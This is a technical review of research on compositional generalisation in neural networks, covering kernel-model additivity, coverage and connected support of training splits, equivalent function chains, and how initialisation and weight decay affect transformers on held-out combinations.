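The transformer of Exoo and colleagues was trained on about 70% of the number pairs and filled in nearly all the rest. The rule behind the table and the positions of the training cells both affect how many cells a learner must train on and which missing cells it can then fill in. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) work this out for kernel models, which are simple enough to allow proofs. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of numbers and learns only the weights for adding them up. Very wide neural networks behave nearly the same way if training hardly changes their hidden layers.

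### The fourth cell of a small table

Suppose the answer to each picture is a number, and training covers three of four cells:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 1 | 3 |
| red | 5 | held out |

A learner could give each colour and each shape a number of its own and add the two. In the trained cells, red is worth 4 more than blue and a circle 2 more than a square, so the red circle gets

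$$f(\text{red circle}) = f(\text{red square}) + f(\text{blue circle}) - f(\text{blue square}) = 5 + 3 - 1 = 7 .$$

If the rule is instead exclusive-or, the answer is 1 when the object is red or a circle but not both, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the blue square is 0, and the red square and blue circle are both 1. The red circle should be 0, but the same learner gives it 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If it has to choose between 0 and 1, it will choose 1.

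It would be unfair to blame the learner for this, since three cells don't determine the fourth. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore use a larger task with the same structure, transitive equivalence. Six items form two hidden groups, A, B, C and D, E, F, and the learner must decide whether two items belong together. Having learned that A goes with B and B with C, it should infer that A goes with C. Suppose the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are held out, and a positive output means "together". If the output is one number for the first item plus one for the second, then

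$$f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C) .$$

Correct answers would make the left side positive and the right side negative. An additive learner therefore gets at least one of the four pairs wrong, whatever numbers it has learned.

### Why a kernel model can only add

The proof rests on how similar the model's lists of numbers are for different inputs. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. Call it $\kappa_1$ for two cells that share a colour or a shape, and $\kappa_0$ for two cells that share nothing. A kernel model's answer is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to all the training examples, with a learned weight $a_i$ for each example. No training example shares both values with a held-out cell, so its answer is

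$$f = \kappa_0 \sum_{\text{all}} a_i + (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)\Big( \sum_{\text{same colour}} a_i + \sum_{\text{same shape}} a_i \Big).$$

The first sum is the same for every cell, the second depends only on the colour, and the third only on the shape. A trained cell also has its own term, which lets the model fit any training table, so the limit appears only on held-out cells.

With more than two components, the model can also use groups of components that occurred together in training:

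$$f(z) = \sum_{J \in \text{Conj}(z)} f_J(z_J) .$$

Here $z$ is the list of components in the input, and $\text{Conj}(z)$ contains every group of those components that appears together in some training example. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. For a small blue cube, the model can add a learned value for "small cube" if the training data contained small cubes in other colours. Camposampiero and colleagues revealed this loophole with their ladder.

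The theorem has two main assumptions. Training changes only the final weights, and the similarity between two inputs depends only on the components they share, so orange can't be more similar to red than blue is. The second assumption is deliberate, because a model could use such a resemblance to generalise without recombining anything. This assumption still holds after the inputs pass through a very wide network with random weights, so the limit still applies when fixed layers are added.

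### Failing a task that addition solves

Kernel models can fail even when adding would give the right answer. In one task, each component stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the model must output the sum of two. Training covers every pair that contains a 0, which is 17 of the 81 pairs and just enough to determine the rest. But the model's answers on the other pairs are too close to zero by a constant factor

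$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S} .$$

Here $p$ is the number of values that appear with every other value in training, and $S$ is the share of the model's representation that each single component gets. $S$ is at most one half, and the remaining $1 - 2S$ goes to the pair as a whole. With $p = 1$ and $S = 0.4$, $m$ is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. Raising $p$ to 4 raises $m$ to 0.89. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shrinkage a memorisation leak. Training spreads what it learns over all the available numbers, so part of each trained answer is stored as a memory of that pair, which doesn't help with new pairs. As more layers of a common type are added to a random network, the pair's share approaches 100% and the model becomes a lookup table.

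For yes/no answers, a leak can flip the result. Take the four by four grid with the diagonal held out, and the rule that the answer is "yes" for a circle or square in red or blue. Set the similarity of identical cells to 1, of cells with nothing in common to 0, and of cells that share one value to $s$. Solving the equations gives an output for the red circle of

$$\frac{2s(4s-1)}{1+4s} ,$$

where a positive number means "yes". If $s$ is above 1/4, the model gets all four diagonal cells right. Below that, it wrongly answers "no" for the red circle and the blue square and scores 50%. If the rule is an exclusive-or of the same two conditions, the output is $2s/(1+4s)$ on the whole diagonal. The correct answer is "no" in all four cells, so the model scores 0% for any positive $s$.

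Shortcuts are another cause of failure. In a task called context dependence, one component, the context, determines which of two features decides the category. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out all nine pairs of values in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. In context 1, where feature 1 decides, this leaves 18 pairs in category 1 and 9 in category 2. The proportions are reversed in context 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorise the rest, but it will then get every held-out case wrong. When only four of the nine pairs are left out, the context predicts 9/16 of the training cases, and a much wider range of kernel models generalise.

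### Deep networks on the same tasks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of image network on the same tasks, using pictures of digits or everyday objects as components. A conjunction-wise additive formula predicted the networks' average answers on held-out combinations well. The networks also had the leak, and it mostly shrank when training included more rows and columns of the table, as the theory predicts. In the hardest version of context dependence, they scored below chance. The theory does not predict the exact size of these effects, because training changed the hidden layers, which the theorem assumes stay fixed.

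That change can also remove the limit. Small networks whose weights started near zero answered the new pairs in transitive equivalence correctly by using the same hidden unit for AB, BC and AC, which a kernel model can't learn to do. A convolutional network also improved on new pairs of digits when the digits were far enough apart in the picture, but did not generalise at all when they lay on top of each other.

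Passing an additive task is therefore only weak evidence of flexible reuse. It rules out a lookup table, but a learner that never changes its representation can also pass. This objection partly applies to contextual retrieval, because for fixed objects, the output in a held-out setting is the sum of the outputs in two trained settings minus the output in a third. In the worked example, the settings (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) give −0.02, 0.31 and 1.03, and −0.02 + 0.31 − 1.03 is −0.74, the correct output for (2, 1). A network that can carry out each request separately only has to add, so the failure of standard attention is more informative than a success would have been. The remainders in the task of Exoo and colleagues are harder, because no sum of separate scores for the two numbers can identify the right remainder for every pair.

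### Tasks built from K of M parts

Two attributes with four values each give only 16 combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) study tasks that combine up to $K$ of $M$ parts, so the number of possible tasks grows very fast as $K$ and $M$ increase. There are 28 ways to choose two parts out of eight, but 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32.

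In their main family of tasks, each part $k$ is a matrix of random numbers $\Theta_k$. A task is a function that turns 16 input numbers $x$ into 16 output numbers:

$$f_z(x) = \Omega \, \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_{k} z_k \Theta_k x \Big) .$$

The weight $z_k$ is between 0.5 and 1 for the chosen parts and 0 for all others. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the matrix $\Omega$ is the same for all tasks. Because of the ReLU, adding and subtracting the outputs of known combinations isn't enough to predict the output of a new one. Suppose parts A, B, C and D contribute 2, −3, 1 and 4 to one hidden number. Then AC gives 3, AD gives 6 and BC gives 0. The rule from the small table gives 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 for BD, but the correct value is 1.

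The learner is a plain multilayer perceptron, without attention or modules. It receives $x$ and a code for the task. Redhardt and colleagues scored it by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. They held out between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks. With 99% or more held out, scores on new tasks rose as the family grew from about a thousand tasks to a million. Larger networks also did better if they had enough training tasks, even though they had more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed for a score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and transformers needed fewer training tasks than the perceptrons did.

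Holding out a high share of tasks is a weaker test when the family is large, because training can still include many tasks similar to the test tasks. If 99% are held out, a family of a thousand tasks leaves ten for training, but a family of a million leaves ten thousand. If each task combines six parts out of 32, it has 156 neighbours that share five of its six parts. With a random 1% of the tasks in training, about 79% of the held-out tasks have at least one neighbour there. Some of the success could therefore come from groups of parts that the network learned as a unit.

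This may also explain part of the contrast with Camposampiero and colleagues, whose strictest test excludes every training example that shares two attribute values with certain test cases. Most of their image networks did poorly on it, and training them for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference. Giving a standard image network a separate first layer for each attribute helped much more, raising its accuracy on held-out combinations by 23 points on average with at most 16% more weights. The two studies differ in many other ways, though, and the image networks had to extract the attributes from pixels.

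Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a perceptron can approximate any task in their main family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to $M$, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. The theorem shows that such a perceptron exists, but they leave open whether training finds it. In their experiments, the form of the task code mattered little. With 16 parts and up to three per task, they tried a plain list of the weights, an instruction in words, scrambled codes and a set of worked examples, and scores were between 0.95 and 1.00 for all of them.

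### Coverage and connection

The choice of training tasks mattered much more. Every part has to occur somewhere in training, a condition called compositional support. That isn't always enough, and Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) introduced a stricter condition, connected support, in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*. Draw a dot for each trained combination and join two dots if they share a part. The support is connected if one can get from any dot to any other along these lines. Here are two ways to choose training cells from the grid of colours and shapes:

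| Training set | Chains of cells that share a colour or shape |
|---|---|
| Seven cells, connected | red star – red triangle – red square – red circle – blue circle – green circle – yellow circle |
| Eight cells, disconnected | red circle – red square – blue square – blue circle; separately, green triangle – green star – yellow star – yellow triangle |

Both sets include every colour and every shape. If the rule is additive, the seven connected cells determine all sixteen answers. In general, an additive table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns needs $r + c - 1$ connected cells. The eight disconnected cells do not determine the rest. One could add 10 to the values of red and blue and subtract 10 from those of circle and square, and every trained answer would stay the same. The answer for a red triangle, however, would be 10 higher. No learner can find out from the training data which version is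 right, so a failure there isn't evidence of memorisation. (If the model only has to name the colour and the shape, the problem disappears, because training gives the right word for each part separately.)

Redhardt and colleagues show that the same ambiguity exists in their task family. When the parts form two groups that never mix, different sets of matrices can produce identical training tasks but different mixed ones. In experiments with 16 parts and up to three per task, generalisation was worse when one part was missing from training or when the parts formed two separate groups. It was not worse when a few parts were much more common than the others, but it dropped noticeably when some parts were very rare and typically occurred in a single training task. They suggest that a network can memorise a part that it sees so seldom. Counting the training combinations for each part is therefore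 a useful check, though a high count does not rule out a mismatch in the positions where the parts occur.

### Reading the parts from hidden activations

Redhardt and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict a task's parts from the hidden activations, and tested the probes on held-out tasks. The better the probe did, the better the network did on those tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 to 1.00 across different amounts of data, model sizes and task codes in the main family. When the input was the plain list of parts, the parts were perfectly readable at the start, but networks that failed on new tasks had lost this information in their deeper layers. Supplying the parts separately is therefore not enough to make a network succeed on new tasks.

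They found a weaker relationship in four image generators, which had to draw things like a panda that wears a Hawaiian shirt and has melons for eyes. Across 27 kinds of prompt, $R^2$ was between 0.49 and 0.76. Neither result shows that the networks used this information, because more training data could have improved both the answers and the probes' scores.

### One attention head matches colour and shape

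The experiments so far do not show how a network combines two attributes step by step. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, traced the whole calculation in a very small transformer. In their task, RefEx, the network gets a six-by-six board of coloured objects and a short command such as "red cylinder", and must pick the cell containing that object. They kept certain combinations, such as green squares as targets, out of training.

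A network with one attention layer and one head got 100% of the held-out combinations right, though for the green squares Sikarwar and colleagues first had to modify the training data. It also got 100% when the command included a size, although "small" depends on the other objects on the board. The head compares each object with the words of the command and adds a large amount to the object's score for each word that fits. For "red cylinder", a red cylinder gets two such amounts, a red circle gets one, and a green square gets none. The network then picks the position with the highest score. Sikarwar and colleagues also wrote down a simplified set of weights that follows this scheme, and it solved every test.

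This is reuse, because the match for "red" is the same whatever the shape. But it only requires adding a score for colour to a score for shape, which even a very limited learner can do according to Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory. A harder version of RefEx identifies the target through another object, for example "green square same size red cylinder". The network must find the cylinder before it can look for a green square of the same size. A network with one layer scored 79% on ordinary test cases but only 32% and 34% on two kinds of held-out combinations. With two layers, it scored about 99% on all three. Apparently, one layer can add up matches within a single search, but a search that depends on the result of another needs a second layer.

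### A published test that was unfair

Sikarwar and colleagues based RefEx on ReaSCAN, a larger benchmark in which a network must also move an agent to the target. One of its splits tests whether a network can handle deeper nesting. In training, the longest commands join two conditions with "and". An example, leaving out colours and sizes, is "the cylinder that is in the same column as the circle and the square", where both conditions apply to the cylinder. The test replaces "and" with a second "that is", as in "the square that is in the same row as the cylinder that is in the same column as the circle", where the second condition applies to the cylinder, not to the square.

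The best transformer scored only 27% on this split. In training, "that is" always introduced a condition on the target, just as "and" did, so a network could treat the two as synonyms and get every training example right. To test whether the transformer did this, Sikarwar and colleagues replaced the second "that is" in each test command with "and". The network gave the same answer as before in 93% of cases, and 99% of its answers were correct for the reworded commands. It had learned a rule that fits the training data and applied it consistently, so its low score is not clear evidence that it failed to generalise.

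A network that always attached "that is" to the nearest noun would also have fitted the training data, and it would have passed the test. The split therefore measures which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data equally well, not whether it can handle nesting at all. Sikarwar and colleagues made a fairer version by adding commands with two nested conditions to the training set and testing on three. Their model scored 85.6% on this version.

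They also checked which part of the task was hard. When the command included the correct location of the target, the network scored 99.9% on every split, including the unfair one. So it could move the agent, and almost all the errors came from choosing the wrong object. Without this check, readers could have mistaken the low scores for a weakness in producing new sequences of actions.

### How many splits to test

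There are many fair ways to split the same grid. On the four by four grid, there are 1,812 ways to hold out four cells while keeping every colour and shape in training. On an eight by eight grid, there are almost $5 \times 10^{14}$ ways to hold out a quarter of the cells. The choice of split can affect the result a lot, as it did in Abramov's experiment. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) reports a related effect for models that predict the attributes of things such as animals or tools. Their accuracy fell as the test categories became less similar in meaning to the training categories.

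Camposampiero and colleagues test combinations of every pair of attributes with a single training run. They mark a range of values for each attribute, for example the last two colours, the last two shapes and the last two sizes. For every pair of attributes, they remove from training all objects whose values for both attributes are in the marked ranges. The removed objects together form the test set. Holding out combinations of one pair at a time would require training a new model for each pair. With six attributes, that would be 15 training runs for each network design.

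On average, accuracy was 11.6% lower with this method than with separate runs for each pair, at least partly because it removed 40% of the data instead of 10%. The main trends were the same, with the plainest networks doing worst and networks with a separate part for each attribute doing best. So the method can compare designs with fewer runs, but its scores are not interchangeable with those from separate pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues also kept the size and position of the removed region fixed, so the results don't average over different choices of held-out cells. If that position is easy or hard, every model's score will be higher or lower as a result.

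On a small grid, it is practical to vary the position of the held-out cells as well. Shifting the diagonal of a four by four grid one column to the right, with the last cell wrapping round to the first column, gives a new split that still leaves every colour and shape in three trained cells. The original split and the three shifted ones together hold out each of the sixteen cells exactly once. Five random seeds per split give 20 training runs, enough to tell whether a low score comes from the model, one unlucky seed or a few difficult cells.

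## Chains of functions

In a chain of functions, each function takes the output of the previous one as its input. A model therefore has to carry out the steps in order or know what the whole chain does, whereas on the grid of colours and shapes it can work out the colour and the shape in either order. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. It resembles the lookup tables of Liška and colleagues, but has thousands of chains instead of 64.

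### Five functions and six symbols

Each input names five functions and then gives a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. In the main experiments, every function is a one-to-one substitution, which might turn each 3 into an 8 and each 8 into a 1. Each of the five places in the chain has four functions of its own, plus the identity function, which leaves the string unchanged, so there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ chains. A direct model learns to write only the final string, while a step-by-step model learns to write the string after each function, ending with its answer.

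Step-by-step models trained on 100 random chains got 100% of the symbols right across all 3,125 chains, and those trained on 50 got 98%. A model trained only on chains with at most one function other than the identity got 14%, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding ten random chains to its training data raised this to 93%.

The direct models did much worse. Ramesh and colleagues averaged their scores over all chains, including the trained ones, so the right comparison is with a lookup table that guesses on untrained chains:

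| Trained chains | Direct model | Perfect memory plus guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 68% |

The two columns are so close that the direct models probably did not recombine anything, even when trained on nearly two thirds of the chains.

The step-by-step model likely does better because its task is easier. It runs the whole network again for every symbol it writes, so it needs only one stored copy of each function. A direct model has to complete all five steps in a single pass, with later layers building on the results of earlier ones. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with as many layers as functions can do this, so a solution exists that the direct models did not learn. In the step-by-step models, attention seems to select the next function and the symbol it applies to, while the multilayer perceptrons apply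 the function. When the researchers read out answers between layers, accuracy jumped after the perceptrons and rarely after attention.

Direct models did succeed on another set of chains, each combining one of 25 substitutions with one of 25 reorderings of the string. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the direct model scored 99% over all of them, and so at least 98% on the pairs it had not seen. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this worked because a substitution changes the symbols and a reordering changes their positions. The two functions also give the same result in either order, so the model doesn't have to compute one before the other. This makes the task more like naming a colour and a shape than applying two lookup tables in turn.

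### Different chains, same function

A held-out chain may be new only in name. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains $F$ and $F'$ equivalent on a set of inputs $\mathcal{S}$ if

$$F(x) = F'(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Under composition equivalence, a model trained on $F$ can answer for $F'$ without having learned any of the separate steps, provided it has learned that the two names are equivalent.

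Take three of the string functions that they use. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. The inputs contain six different letters, so mode applied to a fresh input always returns its alphabetically first letter. There are six orders in which to apply the three functions, but they give only two different results:

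| Order | Input "dcfoji" | Input "kacoft" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before mode, sort anywhere | i | a |
| Mode before filter, sort anywhere | nothing | a |

If filter comes before mode, the chain returns the input's alphabetically first vowel. If mode comes before filter, the chain returns the input's alphabetically first letter if that letter is a vowel, and nothing otherwise. Suppose training includes "sort, filter, mode" and "sort, mode, filter", and the other four orders are held out for the test. Each held-out order then computes the same function as one of the trained chains.

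To measure how common this is in a test, Pruthi and colleagues compute the share of test chains that have an equivalent in training. With $A$ for the training chains, $B$ for the test chains and $[F]$ for all the chains equivalent to $F$,

$$\delta = \frac{\left|\{F_B \in B : [F_B] = [F_A] \text{ for some } F_A \in A\}\right|}{|B|}.$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 1. If training had the three orders with filter before mode and the test had the other three, $\delta$ would be 0.

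The identity function makes some chains equivalent even when all the other functions are different. Researchers often add it as padding so that short and long chains fill the same number of places. In one set of chains from Ramesh and colleagues, the same four functions and the identity are available in all five places. There are still 3,125 chains, but only $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}365$ distinct functions, because "A, then nothing four times" does the same as "nothing four times, then A". These equivalences can't explain the direct models' scores in the table above, because each place in those chains had its own functions.

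Pruthi and colleagues show that adding an identity function to each chain can greatly raise test scores. Their original chains use six random substitutions, each exactly once, which gives 720 possible orders. Adding the identity makes chains of seven functions, with $7! = 5{,}040$ possible orders. These form 720 groups of seven equivalent chains, since the identity can go in any of seven places. If a random fifth of the chains is held out, a test chain has no equivalent in training only if its other six versions are also held out. The chance of that is about $0.2^6$, or one in 16,000. Direct models scored close to 100% on this split, compared with 0% without the identity.

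The 0% result holds for every chain length from two to six, although the models had learned the trained chains well enough to apply them to new strings. The models had three layers and still failed on chains of two functions, and networks with twelve layers showed the same pattern, so a lack of layers is not a convincing explanation. Step-by-step models were near perfect in all these settings when the test chains were the same length as the trained ones.

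### Holding out whole classes

Pruthi and colleagues had to find the equivalences for the second set of functions by experiment. Besides sort, filter and mode, this set includes functions that shift each letter one place forward in the alphabet, join two strings, and join two strings without repeating any letter. Many chains of these functions agree on some inputs and differ on others. For example, sorting and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then sorting unless the string contains a z, which becomes an a. The two chains agree on a fresh six-letter input 77% of the time.

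The researchers ran every pair of chains on 1,000 random inputs and recorded how often the outputs matched. They linked any two chains that matched on more than 1% of the inputs, then grouped chains connected by these links, directly or through other chains, into classes. The 720 chains of six functions formed 14 classes. The researchers first put whole classes in either training or test, which made $\delta$ 0. They then raised $\delta$ by swapping about half the members of a test class with members of a training class.

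Direct models scored 0.4% when no classes were shared, 10% when half were, 45% when 70% were, and 78% when all were. Having an equivalent in training therefore helped a great deal but did not guarantee success. Scores were lower for small classes. On the random substitutions with padding, the models had to be trained on four or five of the seven versions before they got the others right. Gemma 3-1B, a small pre-trained language model, depended on shared classes in the same way after further training on the task.

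The threshold of 1% is low, and raising it changes the results completely. At a threshold of 95%, only chains that nearly always agree are grouped together, so chains that agree on 90% of inputs can end up on opposite sides of the split, even though the two sides nominally share nothing. The third column of the table is a baseline worked out from the method. It gives an upper limit on the score of a model that answers each test chain by copying a single trained one, since no test chain matches any training chain on a larger share of inputs than the threshold.

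| Threshold | Direct model, 0% shared | Limit for copying one trained chain | Direct model, 100% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 75% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 95% | 91% |

All the scores from the second row down are below what copying could achieve, so none of them is evidence of recomposition. This includes the 84% of new functions that direct models get right under the 95% threshold. The 4% in the first row is slightly above the limit, but a model can exceed that limit by copying different chains for different inputs.

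The low threshold also means that a series of weak matches can put two chains in the same class even if they never agree. The classes also differ in which functions come last. Most chains in one class end with a shift after the two strings have been joined, while most in another end with the two joining functions. Holding out a whole class may therefore remove most examples of a function in a particular place, which makes the test harder for any model. The random substitutions don't have this problem, so the 0% result on them is stronger evidence.

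Step-by-step models can also exploit equivalences. They sometimes wrote a correct final string after incorrect intermediate ones on the string functions, but never on the random substitutions without padding. Testing whether a step-by-step model follows the steps therefore requires scoring all of them.

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model Llama3-8B. The model had to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that has several solutions for each problem. The researchers picked nine functions with six programs each. They added four of the six programs to the training data for none, five or all nine of the functions, keeping the total number of training examples constant. Accuracy rose substantially for functions with programs in the training data and only slightly for the others, even when the researchers replaced the function names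 with random strings.

That fits their account, but it is weaker evidence than the toy task. Training on other programs that implement a function also teaches a model what outputs to expect from that function, which would help even a model that works through the code. The programs use different libraries and are not built from a fixed set of parts, so nobody can tell which combinations are new. Pruthi and colleagues accept that equivalence may not be the only cause of the improvement. They limit their main findings to chains and leave branching structures as an open question.

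### Functions in unfamiliar places

Even a chain with no equivalent in training can be an unfair test, if training rarely shows a function in the place where the test needs it. To measure component coverage, which they call module coverage, Pruthi and colleagues compare how often each function occurs in each place. Let $T_j$ be the function in place $j$ of a chain of length $k$. The position-wise shift is

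$$D_{pos} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{KL}\big(P_{test}(T_j) \,\|\, P_{train}(T_j)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} .$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the test uses a function in a place where training never had it. The pair-wise shift applies the same divergence to neighbouring functions $T$ and $T'$ anywhere in the chain:

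$$D_{pair} = D_{KL}\big(P_{test}(T, T') \,\|\, P_{train}(T, T')\big).$$

For chains of two functions, this measure is infinite whenever a chain is held out, because the pair is the whole chain. The measure is informative only for longer chains.

The first formula also works for the contextual retrieval task, with its twelve trained and four held-out settings, if each search counts as a place and the requested feature as the function in it. The first search requests features 2 and 3 half the time each in the held-out settings, but only 1/6 of the time each in the trained ones, so its divergence is

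$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1/2}{1/6} + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1/2}{1/6} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

The second search has the same divergence for features 1 and 3, so the average is also 1.10 nats. Holding out the diagonal instead would give 0, and the most uneven sampling weights that Pruthi and colleagues use give about 5.3 nats. The retrieval split is thus moderately uneven, which may explain some of the loss on its held-out settings.

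Pruthi and colleagues varied the shift by making half of the functions more likely at each position in the chain during training and the other half more likely in the test. As $D_{pos}$ rose, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on the string functions, where equivalences offer shortcuts. Uneven sampling can also reduce the number of distinct chains, from 360 to 50 at the extreme, so the researchers trained control models on equally few chains without any shift. Models trained with the shift were still less accurate than these controls. The pair-wise shift reduced accuracy only slightly on the random substitutions until some pairs were missing from training altogether. Checking for connected support would reveal such gaps, but not differences in frequency.

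Ramesh and colleagues had already found an extreme case. They trained a step-by-step model on 100 chains in which every function always appeared in its own position. The model was perfect on new chains of this kind, but scored between 10% and 13%, about the level of guessing, when functions moved to other positions. It had learned each function together with its position, even though it wrote out the steps. Training on the single functions, ten ordinary chains and 100 chains with functions out of position raised the score to at least 48%, even when all five functions had moved.

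Changing the length of the chain causes similar trouble. The step-by-step models of Pruthi and colleagues did well only on lengths close to the one they had trained on. However, shorter chains were padded with identity functions, so changing the length also changed how often each function appeared in each position. These failures therefore do not show that length itself was the problem.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is trained towards those that earn a reward, seems to help with longer chains. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, first trained a language model on written solutions to chains of three string functions. The model then got 4.8% of new chains of four right. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. In another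 experiment with chains of two and three functions, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 30% to 67%. The gains were largest when the two training stages had no chains in common and smallest when the first stage covered all the chains in the second. Separate sets also expose the model to more chains in total, which may account for part of the difference. Kong and colleagues define an unseen chain by its combination of functions, so some of their test chains may have equivalents in training.

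### Additions that a small transformer can learn to combine

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models "fail to generalize to compositions that produce novel end-to-end functions". They trained all their small models with one recipe, but other experiments suggest that the recipe matters, in particular the size of the initial random weights and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

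In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a transformer a number between 20 and 100, followed by two symbols and some irrelevant numbers. Each symbol is one of four, which stand for +5, +1, −2 and −8. Given 23 and the symbols for +5 and +1, the model must answer 29 directly. Fourteen of the sixteen ordered pairs of symbols occur in training, and the two that combine −2 with −8 are held out.

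Addition could easily produce equivalences. If the functions were +1, +2, +3 and +4, then "+1, +4" would do the same as "+2, +3", and training on one would give away the other. A table of the totals shows whether this happens with the four functions that Zhang and colleagues chose:

| | +5 | +1 | −2 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +10 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| +1 | +6 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| −2 | +3 | −1 | −4 | −10, held out |
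| −8 | −3 | −7 | −10, held out | −16 |

The order of the two functions doesn't affect the output, so the two held-out pairs are equivalent. No trained pair shares their total of −10, and chains with different totals give different outputs for every input. A model therefore can't get the held-out pairs right by copying a trained pair.

The outcome depended on the size of the initial weights, which had a standard deviation of $1/d^{\gamma}$ in a layer with $d$ inputs. With 100 inputs, that is 0.40 for $\gamma = 0.2$, 0.10 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.025 for $\gamma = 0.8$. With large initial weights, the models did poorly even on new examples of trained pairs. With medium ones, they learned the trained pairs but failed on the held-out ones. With small ones, they got both right. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to smaller initial weights. Some models in the middle group gave the same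 wrong answer for both held-out orders, because they had learned that order doesn't matter but not what each symbol does.

In a two-layer version, Zhang and colleagues also blocked the information from the second symbol. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 + 5 and 27 + 1, then produced similar activations in models that had started with small weights, but mostly not in models from the middle group. This suggests that the successful models compute the first sum as an intermediate step, although similar activations alone do not show that the answer depends on that sum.

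An earlier experiment tested the two explanations against each other. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to subtract 6 instead of 10 when given −2 followed by −8, then tested it on the reverse order. A model that treats the two orders as equivalent would subtract 6, and one that applies the separate functions would subtract 10. Models with fairly large initial weights subtracted 6, and those with small ones subtracted 10. As with the unfair ReaSCAN split, either answer fits the training data. The researchers tried nine learning rates per setting and, for each of the two answers, kept the rate that produced it most often. The reported accuracies therefore show what each setting can lead to, and may be higher than in a typical run.

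These experiments show that a direct model can produce a total that was not in its training data. But addition is an easy case, for the reason Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory gives. Adding the totals for "−2, +5" and "+5, −8" (3 and −3) and subtracting the total for "+5, +5" (10) gives −10, the total for the missing pair "−2, −8". A model that represents numbers along a line can therefore find this total without applying one function to the result of another. Random lookup tables lack the regularity that makes this possible.

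### Random permutations

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) replaces the additions with eight random permutations of sixteen symbols. The model, a two-layer transformer, receives one symbol and the names of two permutations, and must output the final symbol directly. Of the 64 ordered pairs of permutations, 45 appear in training with all sixteen symbols, and 19 are held out.

Exact equivalences are extremely unlikely, since there are about $2 \times 10^{13}$ permutations of sixteen symbols. But two random permutations agree on one symbol out of sixteen on average, so a 1% threshold would put all 64 pairs into a single class and rule out any test. The threshold worked for the random substitutions of Pruthi and colleagues because all six letters of a string had to match. For Ali's task, a better check is how well copying could do. For a typical held-out pair, the most similar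 of 45 random permutations agrees with the right answer on just under a quarter of the symbols.

Without weight decay, the models got 15% of the held-out cases right. With constant weight decay, they got 91%. With stronger weight decay applied only from step 5,000 to step 10,000 of 20,000, they got 93%. Scores this far above the copying baseline are good evidence that the models applied one permutation to the result of the other.

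The success is sensitive to weight decay, depth and initial weights. In a second set of runs, constant weight decay gave 77%, with a standard deviation of 27 points over three seeds. With four layers, it gave 15%, and even well-timed weight decay gave only about 50%. Too much weight decay also ruined the results. Smaller initial weights did not help, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had found. Eight of twelve seeds got more than half of the held-out cases right with a standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with all twelve at about 0.14. In a network of the same width, the settings that Zhang and colleagues call $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ would correspond to 0.125 and 0.036, so Ali did not go as low as the smaller of these in these runs. Small weights also take longer to grow, and training stopped after a fixed number of steps.

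Ali's explanation of the timing is less convincing than the scores. Weight decay from step 0 to 5,000 left accuracy at 15%, which Ali interprets as no effect. But starting this 5,000-step window 100 steps later raised accuracy to 61%, and starting it 400 steps later raised it to 93%. The first two windows share 4,900 steps, so decay in those steps can't be useless. Strong decay at the very start may do damage, since constant decay was only a quarter as strong and did no such harm. Ali's theory does not settle this, because its simplified model represents composition as a single shared matrix multiplied by a number, which could not produce 64 different permutations. The timing effect also did not appear in addition with remainders, a task known for delayed generalisation.

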